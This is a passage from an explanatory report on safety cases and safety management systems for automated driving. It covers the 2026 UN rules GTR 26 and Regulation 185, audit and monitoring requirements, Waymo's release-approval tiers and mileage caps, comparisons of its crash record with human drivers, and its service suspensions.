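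None of the three announcements about safety cases lists a fault the reviewers found or includes an opinion on whether the company's targets are strict enough. A list of what the company had to fix would be more persuasive than the verdict, because it would show that the reviewers could find problems. Torc plans to have Edge Case assess its framework and its rules for what counts as sufficient evidence. It is sensible to do this before the case is complete, while the rules are still easy to change.

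### Whether safety cases improve decisions

Habli and colleagues note that proponents have claimed many benefits for safety cases, that critics have made plausible objections, and that many people doubt safety cases are worth their substantial cost. Most of those doubts are anecdotal. The researchers add that it is also unknown whether most other safety activities work and justify their cost.

People cite accident records both for and against safety cases. Zotov writes that major accidents in the North Sea kept recurring until regulators introduced safety cases, and have since ceased. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* quotes Leveson's statement that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had "much higher accident rates", and calls it bold. Neither comparison isolates the effect of safety cases, because offshore drilling is dangerous under any system of regulation,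 and governments often introduce safety cases just after a disaster, when accidents would probably decline anyway. Drew Rae (2014), another contributor to the mailing list, pointed out that safety cases are often introduced as part of sweeping reforms, which makes their own effect hard to identify.

HSE's interviews with North Sea managers recorded what the managers thought had changed, which is useful but does not show that they made better decisions. No controlled study seems to compare decisions made with and without a safety case. Even proponents are still trying to fix the basic practice. Hawkins's *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* treats confirmation bias, after-the-fact assurance and paperwork exercises as weaknesses of current practice and offers a method to counter them.

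A smaller experiment could at least compare the remedies. Researchers could plant 20 known faults in copies of a safety case, give the copies to reviewers, and ask a randomly chosen half to list defeaters before they start. If that half found 12 faults on average and the others found 7, a developer would have a good reason to adopt the method, although the result would not show that it prevents crashes. The experiment would need a realistic safety case, but Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues observe that researchers who propose new methods for machine-learning systems often do not publish a complete one.

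## Having the management system and the case assessed by an authority

Where the law requires approval, a company cannot sell a vehicle that the authority has refused, whereas it can ignore a consultant's findings. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body in which governments negotiate technical rules for vehicles, adopted the two sets of ADS rules that provide for official assessment of the SMS and the safety case, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) and UN Regulation No. 185. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that both contain the same technical requirements but enter national law in different ways.

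### Type approval and self-certification

Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval, in which an authority examines a vehicle type before the manufacturer may sell it. The regulation falls under a 1958 treaty whose members recognize one another's approvals, so a manufacturer with a German approval need not repeat the assessment in Japan if both countries apply the regulation. Mutual recognition addresses a commercial worry described in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, that a vehicle developed for one market might not be allowed into others.

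Mutual recognition puts most of the burden on the authority that grants the approval. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether a provision on the competence of authorities also applied to those that only receive another country's approval. The British representative replied that it did not, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Small countries therefore don't have to hire simulation experts, but a careless assessment by one authority can allow poorly assessed cars onto the roads in many countries.

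Local traffic rules are a weak point in this arrangement. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, objected in comments on draft EU rules to relying on an audit to show that a car obeys the traffic rules of countries other than the one that approved it. It wants tests on those other countries' roads as well.

In the United States, no authority approves a vehicle type in advance. The manufacturer certifies that its vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates if defects appear later. GTR 26 falls under a 1998 treaty that accommodates this system, and the regulation does not bind manufacturers directly. Each treaty member adopts some or all of the text through its own process, and NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a member that finds it cannot do so must give the forum its reasons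 in writing.

GTR 26 still doesn't fit well with self-certification. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade association of carmakers and their suppliers, objected that the January draft's provisions on assessing a safety case assume review and approval before deployment, which NHTSA has neither the legal power nor the technical staff to carry out. The association would prefer a rule on documentation, which NHTSA could enforce by auditing records. Membership in one treaty or the other also doesn't always indicate whether a country issues type approvals. Australia belongs to the 1958 treaty but issues none.

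UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* predicted that the rules would enter into force about a month after the vote. That was too early for Regulation 185, because countries can still object until the end of January 2027. Even after that, the regulation will not apply in a country that has given notice that it disagrees or does not intend to apply it yet, according to the United Nations notice.

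### What the management system must contain

The SMS requirements largely follow aviation's four components. The draft guidance for auditors, which GlobalAutoRegs summarizes, and the trade association's comments on the January draft show the main contents:

- Safety policy. The policy has to set out the company's principles and objectives, recognize the risks of ADS work over the whole life cycle, and describe the organization and its safety governance. It also has to give evidence of commitment and explain how the company involves its people in a culture of safety. According to the draft guidance, the accountable executive approves it.
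- Risk management. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation finds these requirements largely consistent with ISO 31000, a general standard on managing risk, but fears that their detail could discourage companies from adopting better methods.
- Suppliers. The manufacturer has to manage safety requirements through its supply chain. This is where a change to a sensor's lens coating should come to light, although the association warns that manufacturers often cannot see beyond their direct suppliers.
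- Safety assurance. The company monitors the ADS with safety performance indicators. A guidance proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* adds separate indicators for whether the SMS itself remains effective.
- Competence and communication. The company manages the qualifications and experience of people whose decisions affect safety, keeps training plans, and maintains channels for sharing safety information inside and outside the organization.

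The approval authority audits all this or designates a technical service (an outside testing and inspection body) to do so. The auditor checks that the safety policy contains each of the listed items.

The January draft was less definite about the audit than about the SMS. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation points out that the draft did not clearly specify what qualifications auditors need or how often audits should take place. It was also unclear whether a company could reuse its ISO 26262 audits and whether one jurisdiction would accept another's audit. Audit frequency matters most when a fleet is growing. If the ride-hailing company doubles its fleet every year and has an audit every three years, the fleet will be eight times as large at the second audit as at the first.

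### What goes into the safety case

According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the safety case consists of a description of the system, a safety concept and the argument itself. For the short-range sensor beside the car, the description would give its position and field of view, and the safety concept would explain what the ADS does when the sensor is dirty or has failed. An amendment from June 2026, recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, lists the possible responses to a failure as fallback operation, backup systems, a diversity of systems, or switching off automated functions. Holding the car at the kerb until somebody cleans the lens would probably count as the last of these.

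The argument has to show both that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk and that it meets the regulation's specific requirements. The association wants these shown separately. In the sensor example, the company's acceptance criterion is at most one injury per 20 million departures, so the company accepts that the car may sometimes hurt somebody. But the January draft also states that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause collisions". If this is taken literally, a company that honestly estimates its residual risk would be showing that it doesn't comply.

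In the United States, that estimate could be used as evidence in court. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation worries that lawyers could obtain the safety case in a civil suit and use its internal analyses as admissions, so it asks for legal protection. This worry is partly self-interested, since the same documents might help an injured person prove negligence. But a company that expects its list of limitations to appear in a lawsuit has a strong reason to keep the list short, which would make the safety case less useful to the assessor too.

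An independent reviewer must assess the case before the authority sees it. The January draft left open whether this reviewer must come from outside the company. The association argues for allowing internal reviewers with enough organizational separation, as ISO 26262 does. Under that approach, Waymo's internal reviewers could qualify. The association also notes that the draft did not specify who is responsible if a reviewer approves a case and a safety problem then emerges.

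The safety case for an approval is narrower than the one a ride-hailing company needs. Under Regulation 185, manufacturers apply for approval of vehicles, from cars and buses to trucks and light four-wheelers. Remote support is still listed for later work. In an October 2026 paper that GlobalAutoRegs summarizes, the United Kingdom suggested considering new requirements for what the ADS does when expected remote support does not arrive. A company that relies on remote staff and nightly washing should therefore include claims about both in its own safety case.

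### Simulation, track and road tests

Manufacturers have to combine three kinds of testing. Simulation covers the most situations, track tests check the simulator, and driving on public roads exposes the vehicle to unplanned events.

The manufacturer has to show that its simulation tools are credible before their results can count. The June amendment requires the manufacturer to document the purpose and limitations of each simulation toolchain. Suppose the sensor team simulates 2,000 departures with somebody beside the car and stages 40 of them on the track with a dummy. The simulation and track results agree in all 30 dry trials, but in 4 of the 10 wet trials the real sensor misses the dummy that the simulated sensor detects. The toolchain is then credible only for dry weather, and the manufacturer has to document this limitation.

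The January draft even required records of the qualifications of staff who work on the simulation. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation calls this inconsistent with a regulation presented as performance-based, and wants assessors to check whether the simulator's output is reliable instead. That is the better test when there are track data to compare the output with. When there are none, as for a high-speed crash between two vehicles, assessors have little evidence to go on, and the competence of the people who built the model is part of it.

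The authority assesses these test environments and then the safety case. It can also run its own tests, which the regulation calls confirmatory tests. The January draft of GTR 26 made these tests optional for each country, and the June amendment clarified that the detailed provisions on track tests apply only when a country conducts or requires such tests.

A few confirmatory tests can reveal a serious omission but cannot verify a low failure rate. If the authority runs ten wet trials on the sensor that misses 30% of people in the wet, it has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7^10) of seeing at least one miss. But a sensor that misses 10% of people, twice the company's limit, has a 35% chance of getting through ten trials without a miss. An assessor learns more by testing conditions that the manufacturer left out than by repeating the ones it covered.

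### Monitoring and reporting

After deployment, the manufacturer must keep measuring how the ADS performs and report to the authority. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organization, describes three kinds of report in the draft GTR: prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical ones, and periodic reports on broader trends. The vehicle must also carry a data recorder. The June amendment requires recorded images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after.

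The thresholds for a reportable occurrence are contentious. One is met when somebody needs medical attention, which the Alliance for Automotive Innovation says could include a person who buys a bandage at a pharmacy. Another is met when the vehicle has to be towed, and a driverless car may need a tow after a light knock to a sensor. The Alliance prefers the thresholds in NHTSA's existing crash-reporting order. The authority would presumably learn of a dirty lens that has hurt nobody only through the periodic report, and only if the company had chosen to count dirty lenses.

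Consumer Reports wants the reports to include the miles driven with the ADS engaged, and this seems essential. If one fleet reports 12 crashes in 6 million miles and another reports 4 in 1 million, the second fleet crashed twice as often per mile, even though it reported fewer crashes.

Authorities also want warning signs that appear before a crash. A European Commission paper from October 2026, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, tested simple indicators on US driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, which means it would rate a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832. But the data came from human drivers, and neither indicator would reveal a problem with people crouching beside a parked car.

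### Why there are few pass marks

The UN rules favour the SMS, the safety case and monitoring over pass/fail tests for several reasons. Sidley notes that the GTR does not prescribe a single, clear-cut performance metric. A traditional vehicle rule can, for example by setting the distance in which brakes must stop a car. Driving has no equivalent metric, because a motorway system and a city taxi face different situations, and a test that suits one may be meaningless for the other.

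A fixed list of tests would also be easy to prepare for. If an authority published 50 track scenarios, a developer could tune its software until it passed all 50 and still know little about how it would handle other situations in the city. Even Waymo's much longer scenario library had large gaps, so a list short enough for an authority to run would leave out far more.

Another reason is that a one-time set of documents goes out of date as the software and the operating area change, so Consumer Reports supports requiring both an SMS and a safety case. The regulators also lacked the knowledge to set limits. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation quotes NHTSA's admission in January 2025 that the data, methods and metrics for ADS performance standards "do not yet exist".

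Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*, a law firm's briefing, gives the rules' overall benchmark as a competent and careful human driver, but neither instrument specifies how to measure it. Under draft guidance that GlobalAutoRegs reproduces, the manufacturer explains how it interprets the benchmark, and the authority should not presume that any one approach is better than another. The guidance's examples of approaches include comparison with a model driver and lists of careful behaviours.

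The same ADS can therefore pass under one manufacturer's definition of careful driving and fail under another's. Suppose one manufacturer compares its ADS with a model driver in 200 simulated conflicts. The ADS passes because it avoids a collision in 155 of them, while the model driver does so in 150. If another manufacturer defines careful driving as slowing to 15 miles per hour beside a double-parked truck, the same ADS would fail because it often passes such trucks at 22 miles per hour.

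### How much depends on the assessor

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that regulating processes does not set a minimum level of safety, because the result depends on the people involved and their judgement. It thinks a third-party reviewer does not remove this subjectivity. The manufacturer has to cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations, but the January draft did not explain how many scenarios are enough. The draft also gave no deadline for the authority's decision, no procedure for settling disagreements and no route of appeal. The association doubts that any jurisdiction currently has the expertise to assess safety cases in the depth the draft implies.

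Much of this is accurate, and Consumer Reports, which usually wants stricter rules than the carmakers do, agrees that the human benchmark needs objective criteria. But while the association warns that approval before deployment would delay technology that improves safety, Consumer Reports warns that without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations", with the manufacturer alone deciding whether its vehicle is safe enough. An assessor's judgement may be unreliable, but the manufacturer's is no more objective, and the manufacturer has a financial interest in the answer.

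The association also asks for measurable thresholds but objects when the rules specify a structure for the argument or detailed conditions for simulation. These positions are hard to combine, because a threshold for collisions in simulation means little unless everyone's simulator meets similar conditions. Despite its complaints, the association urged the United States to vote for the regulation.

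Supporters can reply that fixed tests would not eliminate judgement either, because somebody has to choose the tests. AAMVA (2026), the association of North American motor vehicle administrators, supports the draft's focus on performance-based rather than prescriptive requirements. Monitoring also gives the authority a chance to correct a mistaken approval. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, describes the rules as the start of an evolving framework and not as definitive validation of the technology.

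This reply gives a convincing reason not to set fixed tests in 2026. It is less convincing about the assessors, because learning from monitoring means finding some mistakes only after they reach the road. Authorities could reduce the uncertainty without new tests by publishing their reasons for refusals, with trade secrets removed, so that later applicants and other authorities can see what an assessor considered insufficient.

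### The guidance document

For now, a guidance and interpretation document is supposed to make assessments consistent. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* describes it as a table that sets the legal text beside explanations and examples. Manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies are meant to use it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the May 2026 draft explains the requirements without adding obligations, so it can help an assessor interpret "sufficient" evidence but cannot require a specific number of scenarios.

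The document is still a draft. Some countries wanted it early, while others feared that a faster timetable would disrupt their national consultations. The working party reviewed a revised version in September 2026 and sent it to the forum's November session as an informal paper (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). The version for that session is dated 13 November. Formal adoption could come in March 2027. If Regulation 185 is not delayed, the first applicants could therefore have only draft guidance for about two months after the regulation enters into force.

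Under their new mandate, which GlobalAutoRegs reproduces, the negotiators also expect at least two rounds of amendments to both regulations. Their working group is due to meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026 to discuss approvals, the safety case and in-service reporting, according to the agenda on GlobalAutoRegs. Japan has proposed looking at end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions, because investigators may struggle to trace why such a system crashed. In a separate series of workshops, which began on 15 October, authorities and manufacturers can compare how they apply the rules.

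### European, Chinese, British and American rules

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) set type-approval rules for the ADS of fully automated vehicles in the European Union four years before the UN vote. Its current consolidated text dates from 24 March 2026. China released a mandatory standard in August 2026. GlobalAutoRegs records that China's representative had told the UN working party in January that the national rules would build on the draft GTR and add more detailed provisions.

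Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024, but much of the detail depends on later rules. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. In June 2026 the UK government (2026) published draft safety principles, with sections on how to identify careful and competent driving and on the UN regulation.

US federal law requires neither an SMS nor a safety case. *An Overview of the NHTSA Office of Automation Safety Activities* (Balk, 2026) describes a federal role made up of safety standards, exemptions, defects and research, alongside the states' own laws. NHTSA will take comments until 31 July 2027 on its planned voluntary guidance, which may cover SMSs and safety cases. It has also asked to renew its mandatory incident reports for three years, in a version it says is streamlined. A discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives'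 *SELF DRIVE Act* (2026) would add safety standards for ADS to federal law.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless vehicles, included a safety case in its draft regulations. The DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Second Modified Regulatory Text* (2026) explains that a January 2026 revision removed the word "completed" from its definition of a safety case because manufacturers have to keep refining the document.

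| Rules | What the developer needs | Who checks | Date or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Both an SMS and a safety case | The authority that grants the approval, or its technical service | End of January 2027 at the earliest |
| GTR 26 | Both | Depends on national law | Adopted 24 June 2026; takes effect through national rules |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | An SMS, and documents showing that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk | Type-approval authorities | In force since 2022; current text from March 2026 |
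| China's mandatory standard | Probably both, since it builds on the draft GTR | National vehicle authorities | Released August 2026 |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Depends on regulations under the Act | The government, which authorizes vehicles | Act passed in 2024; full implementation planned for late 2027 |
| US federal rules | Neither | The manufacturer certifies; NHTSA investigates afterwards | Voluntary guidance in preparation |
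| California's draft rules | A safety case | Department of Motor Vehicles | Still under revision in January 2026 |

A developer who wants to operate in several of these places can prepare one SMS and one main safety case, but should not expect every authority to reach the same decision. Consumer Reports argues that a safety case should not excuse a vehicle from existing federal standards, so a car without a steering wheel may still need an exemption in the United States however good its case is.

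### What to have ready before applying

For an application under Regulation 185, the manufacturer of the ride-hailing company's cars should have these things in place:

- A precise ODD, and a description of each automated feature and of whether it ever relies on a person to take over.
- An SMS that auditors can examine, with a policy approved by the accountable executive, named people with suitable qualifications, training plans and arrangements with suppliers.
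- Records showing what each simulation tool is for, how it compares with track results, and where it stops being reliable.
- A safety case with claims, arguments and evidence, an explanation of how the company interprets the careful-driver benchmark, and an independent review.
- A working data recorder, and a team that can identify a reportable occurrence and notify the authority promptly.
- Cars and engineers available for confirmatory tests.

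The Alliance for Automotive Innovation expects building all this to take years and warns that the cost could fall hardest on small manufacturers and newcomers. The draft GTR's preamble acknowledged a lack of cost data, so nobody can yet check the warning about costs. The association is right that a system already in development is affected most, because its engineers have to rearrange finished work to fit the prescribed structure.

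None of the UN provisions described here sets a minimum grade on a maturity scale like aviation's. On some points the guidance has been moving towards checking only that a process exists. One proposal deletes the expectation that companies actively develop competence through structured training, and refers instead to "the existence and maintenance of SMS training plans". An auditor who followed this wording could accept a training plan even if nobody had been trained under it. Another proposal drops the word "effective" from a passage on communication channels.

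Safety assurance is the main exception, because it concerns whether the SMS works. A proposal in the GlobalAutoRegs records would weaken the text even here, by having assurance "monitor the effectiveness of" safety measures, where the earlier draft aimed to ensure that they remain effective. Monitoring still tests results, but the company chooses the indicators and collects the data.

California recognized that a case matures over time when it removed "completed", but it does not define how mature the first version must be. In Europe and China, too, much will depend on how far an auditor looks beyond the documents. An auditor who checked only that the ride-hailing company had a monitoring procedure would pass it, even with 1,200 unread reports in the queue. An auditor who asked what share of last month's reports somebody had read within 24 hours would find the problem in minutes, so a sensible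 applicant would calculate that figure before the audit.

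## Approving a release and keeping the case current

An authority may audit a developer only once every few years, but the developer's software can change many times in between. The developer therefore has to approve each release itself and keep the safety case accurate as the cars, the cities and the weather change. At Waymo, three groups share the approval, and they decide whether a release may drive and how much.

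### One release through three tiers

Suppose a release would let Waymo's cars drive in denser fog than before. The approval process starts before there are any results, when the technical expert who oversees each qualification method proposes targets for the release. A steering committee of senior technical and management leaders turns the proposals into guidance, which the Safety Board approves or changes.

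Once the tests end, each owner writes a report on the release and presents it to the committee and the board. Favarò and colleagues (2025) add that senior leaders can question the technical experts directly, a useful safeguard because summaries tend to omit caveats. The reports draw on tests of the new release and on road data from earlier releases that behave similarly. Road data would help less than usual with the fog release, because cars running earlier releases stayed out of dense fog. The committee then makes a recommendation, and the board decides.

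Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation. Suppose, as an invented example, that the limit on improper stops is 12 per 100,000 miles and the new release makes 14. People who know the result and have a launch date in mind can easily persuade themselves that 15 would have been a sensible limit. That is harder if the board approved 12 a month earlier. A change of method is also a reason to review the target, because the same target is harder to meet when the scenarios are more difficult.

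Suppose a release misses one of Waymo's twelve criteria but meets the other eleven, and its predicted collision rate is lower than the last release's. Waymo does not rank the criteria, and one failing indicator seldom decides the outcome, so no rule determines whether the release is approved. Favarò and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a missed target delays approval while staff assess how urgent the problem is, so a miss does not automatically lead to rejection.

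A strict veto, under which a single missed target blocks a release, would block many good releases by chance. If a good release had a 5% chance of missing each of twelve independent targets through bad luck, it would be blocked 46% of the time (1 − 0.95^12).

The committee would want to know where the extra stops happen. Under its criterion on impeded progress, Waymo pays particular attention to stops near high-speed routes and estimates how much stopping adds to the collision rate. If most of the extra stops are in fog beside fast traffic, fewer collisions elsewhere do not make them acceptable. In that case, the board could approve the software but exclude dense fog from the ODD.

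This discretion can undo the benefit of fixing targets early, because a board that approves every near miss has in effect loosened its targets. Favarò and colleagues give no figures for how often Waymo approves a release that missed a target. A company that copies the process should record its reasons for each exception and count the exceptions for each criterion.

### Limits that come with the approval

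Keeping fog out of the ODD is one of four controls that Waymo's board can use to limit the risk from a release.

- ODD: the board decides which new conditions the release may drive in.
- Rollout: the release goes to part of the fleet first, under a written plan and with extra monitoring. If 50 of 1,000 cars get it in the first week, a fault that the tests missed affects only those 50.
- Fleet mileage: the board sets a maximum, which limits how often the cars can meet a hazard.
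- Division among cities: two cities may both have rain that the ODD allows, but one may get it on 20 days a year and the other on 120.

A simple calculation shows how a company could set the mileage. Suppose its upper estimate for a new release is 0.5 injury crashes per million miles, and its leaders will accept two expected injury crashes before the next review. The cap is then

2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 million miles.

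Two crashes is only the expected number. If crashes happen independently at the estimated rate, there is a 32% chance of three or more before the cap, so a third crash would not show that the estimate was wrong. But crashes may not be independent, because every car runs the same software and one fault could cause several crashes in the same storm.

The cap also treats all miles alike. Suppose the crash rate is 0.2 per million miles in a dry city and 0.8 in a wet one. Splitting the 4 million miles evenly gives the two expected crashes, but driving three million in the dry city and one million in the wet one gives 1.4, and the reverse gives 2.6. The calculation also ignores the severity of injuries, so a crash that causes a bruise counts the same as one that causes a death.

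More basically, a cap reduces total harm without making any single trip safer. A pedestrian who steps in front of the car faces the same risk in the first mile as in the last. A low cap therefore cannot make an unreasonable risk reasonable, though it can limit the damage if the estimate is wrong. If the estimate is right, a low cap also does harm by leaving more miles to human drivers, who would crash more often. At the human benchmark Waymo uses for its present cities, 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, people driving the same 4 million miles would have about 15 injury crashes.

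Even if the company reached the cap of 4 million miles with no injury crashes, it could say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.75 per million miles, which is higher than its original upper estimate of 0.5. To confirm that estimate from these miles alone, it would need about 6 million without an injury crash. The next review therefore has to combine the road record with tests and simulation, as the first one did.

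### Built in, predicted, then confirmed

Waymo describes this gradual build-up of evidence as a safety determination lifecycle with three stages. During development, engineers build safety into the product and the processes around it. They work to a stated context: the vehicle, how the service operates, the ODD and the intended size of the deployment. For the fog release, they would choose at this stage how far the sensors must see and how slowly the car must drive.

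At the release review, the board relies on a prediction that the remaining risk will be acceptable in that context. After deployment, staff compare the fleet's performance with the prediction, and confidence grows with mileage. Meanwhile, developers use the same field data to work on the next release.

Confidence in a measured crash rate grows slowly. Suppose the true rate is 0.3 injury crashes per million miles. After 4 million miles, the company might have seen one crash, and the 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from 0.01 to 1.4 per million miles. After 100 million miles and 30 crashes, it would run from 0.20 to 0.43. Favarò and colleagues (2023) expected that it would take a number of years to reach high confidence in lagging measures such as crash rates.

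By the time a developer has built up a long driving record, its software has changed, so the record is better evidence about the process that produces releases than about the release now on the road. Waymo itself argues that its record builds confidence that its process will give similar results in new areas. That is reasonable for cities much like those where it already operates, but the record offers less support for its first winter in a city with snow.

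### The crash record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with police-reported crashes of ordinary drivers in the same areas. It gives more weight to the human crash rates in the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

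| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower | 85% to 99% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower | 77% to 85% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower | 79% to 85% lower |

The intervals come from an exact Poisson calculation on the crash counts that Waymo's figures imply (3, 80 and 183). The calculation ignores uncertainty in the human benchmark, so the intervals may differ slightly from those Waymo plots. The serious-injury result is based on only three crashes, but an average human driver would have had about 58 over the same distance.

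These reductions are large, and neither chance nor the most obvious adjustment can explain them. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate falls to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate is still 74% lower. Cars with nobody inside have fewer people to injure, but this does not affect airbag deployments, which fell by the same percentage.

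The reductions vary by crash type and city. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against an expected 404. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, against an expected 169, and these made up almost half of the injury crashes Waymo still had. The injury rate was 90% below the benchmark in San Francisco but 65% below it in Los Angeles, where Waymo's own rate, 0.86 per million miles, was the highest of the five cities. A board dividing miles among cities would want to know each city's figures.

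*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organization, provides some independent support. It examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and included only crashes that a person would normally report to the police, which left 64. Waymo's crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers, and its injury crash rate was 81% below. With 64 crashes, the interval for the 68% figure is about 59% to 75%.

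IIHS found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco and, on a small sample, a rate 4% higher in Austin. The San Francisco result is much less favourable than Waymo's, partly because IIHS included crashes that only damaged property. Waymo (2025) notes that police data in California systematically miss such crashes, which makes human drivers there look safer. This plausibly explains some of the gap, but it is also a good reason to read the injury results together with those that include property damage.

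The benchmark is an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison shows that the cars improve on present traffic, but not that they match a careful driver. Waymo has not driven enough miles to test for a difference in deaths alone. The benchmark does not adjust for the time of day or include freeways, where Waymo's mileage is still small. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California pulled the cars off its freeways in November 2026 as an "imminent hazard" after repeated incidents in construction zones. Waymo's record on surface streets cannot show whether that decision was justified.

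Pooling all the releases also hides recent changes. The reduction in injury crashes has barely changed, from 80% at 7.1 million miles (*Where ADS Crashes Differ*, 2026) to 82% at 220 million (Waymo, 2026). If the injury rate had doubled in the roughly 50 million miles driven between April and June 2026, the overall reduction would have slipped only from 82% to 79%. The pooled figure is good evidence of Waymo's past effect on safety but a poor way to detect a bad release. Waymo bases its claim that a release is safe enough on its safety framework and safety case, and uses the crash record to check them afterwards.

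### Indicators for individual claims

A safety performance indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold, and UL 4600 attaches each one to a claim in the safety case. Herd and Heinemann (2026) explain in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* that crossing the threshold means the claim has failed. They distinguish lagging indicators, which count harm or failures that have already happened, from leading indicators, which give an earlier warning.

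The ride-hailing company with the short-range sensor could use these:

| Claim | Indicator and threshold | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cars leave with clean lenses | At most 25 badly obscured lenses per 10,000 departures | Thin films of mud that the detector does not recognize |
| Staff review every fleet report on time | No unread report older than 24 hours | Reports that someone opened but did not read properly |
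| The car reaches a safe state when it leaves its ODD | At least a stated share of these manoeuvres succeed | Exits that the car never noticed |
| The release has at most 0.5 injury crashes per million miles | Injury crashes per million miles | Any change too small or too recent to show in a few crashes |

Setting a threshold takes some statistics, because a count can exceed its limit by chance. Suppose the true rate of obscured lenses is 20 per 10,000, below the limit of 25, and staff check 10,000 departures a day. The count would exceed 25 on about 11% of days. If they checked all 50,000 daily departures against a limit of 125, a false alarm would happen on fewer than 1% of days. Even so, with 300 indicators that each give a false alarm on 1% of days, the monitoring team would have an average of three false alarms a day to investigate.

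The definition of a reportable crash can also change. In June 2025 a federal amendment removed the requirement to report many crashes that caused no injuries and less than $1,000 of damage, so the number of reported crashes could fall without any change in how the cars drive. Waymo stopped publishing the comparison with human drivers that covered crashes of all severities, because no human benchmark uses the same reporting rule.

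Herd and Heinemann's method turns indicator results into a measure of confidence. It assigns belief, disbelief and uncertainty to each claim, and the three always add up to 1. With r successes and s failures,

belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2).

In Herd and Heinemann's example, a simulated system that recognizes construction cones found 2,334 cones in testing and missed 106. Belief in its performance claim is therefore 2,334/2,442, or 95.6%. If 5 of the next 20 observations on the road were violations, simply adding all 20 to the old counts would lower belief only to 95.4%, because the test observations far outnumber the new ones. Herd and Heinemann therefore add an immediate penalty for violations, while good results raise confidence gradually.

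That makes the measure react faster, but it is no longer an ordinary probability. The method also assumes that successive batches of observations are independent, which is doubtful when a week of rain affects them all. A company could sensibly use the result to decide which claims to investigate first, but not to calculate whether the risk is acceptable.

When an indicator crosses its threshold, Loba and colleagues want engineers to find the root cause before they change the case. Their driverless truck must recognize heavy snow, which is outside its ODD, and the indicator measures how often it fails to. If the threshold rested on a wrong assumption, correcting the assumption may be enough. If the truck is missing heavy snow, it may need better sensors or a narrower ODD, and the argument has to change as well. Raising the threshold is much easier than changing the sensors, so engineers may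 do it even when the truck is at fault. Someone other than the claim's owner should approve any increase, for the same reason that Waymo fixes its targets early.

### When to stop the service

Indicators cover only what somebody thought to measure. Waymo's field safety staff also look for new risks, and for risks that nobody accepted at approval. Their assessments can lead Waymo to suspend all or part of the service, depending on how far the danger extends and how bad the harm could be. Several things triggered suspensions in 2026:

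- Technical findings. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that in May Waymo stopped freeway driving in four areas to improve its software around construction zones. Service on ordinary streets continued.
- A forecast. According to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026), the company stopped rides there from 23 November ahead of storms.
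- An authority's ban. After California's decision in November, Waymo paused freeway driving nationwide. It had allowed this in five of its 13 operating areas, as Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports.

A forecast is the best of these triggers when it works, because the cars stop before they reach the hazard. But it can come too late. The Next Web reports that floods in Atlanta began before the National Weather Service issued a flash-flood alert, and that software restrictions from an earlier recall did not prevent an incident there. So a fleet also needs triggers based on what its own cars detect, such as standing water.

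Failures too rare to show up in testing can happen regularly in a large fleet. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* cites the company's figure of more than 10,000 passages through construction zones a day. At that rate, a failure that happens once in 100,000 passages would occur about every ten days, but a test programme with 1,000 passages would have a 99% chance of missing it.

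The conditions for restarting a service matter as much as those for stopping it. Waymo paused its freeway service in May over concerns about construction zones, resumed it, and paused it again in November over the same concern. A restart is in effect a new approval, so it should have its own target, set before the repair is tested, and a mileage cap that rises as evidence comes in.

### Updating at each release or when a claim fails

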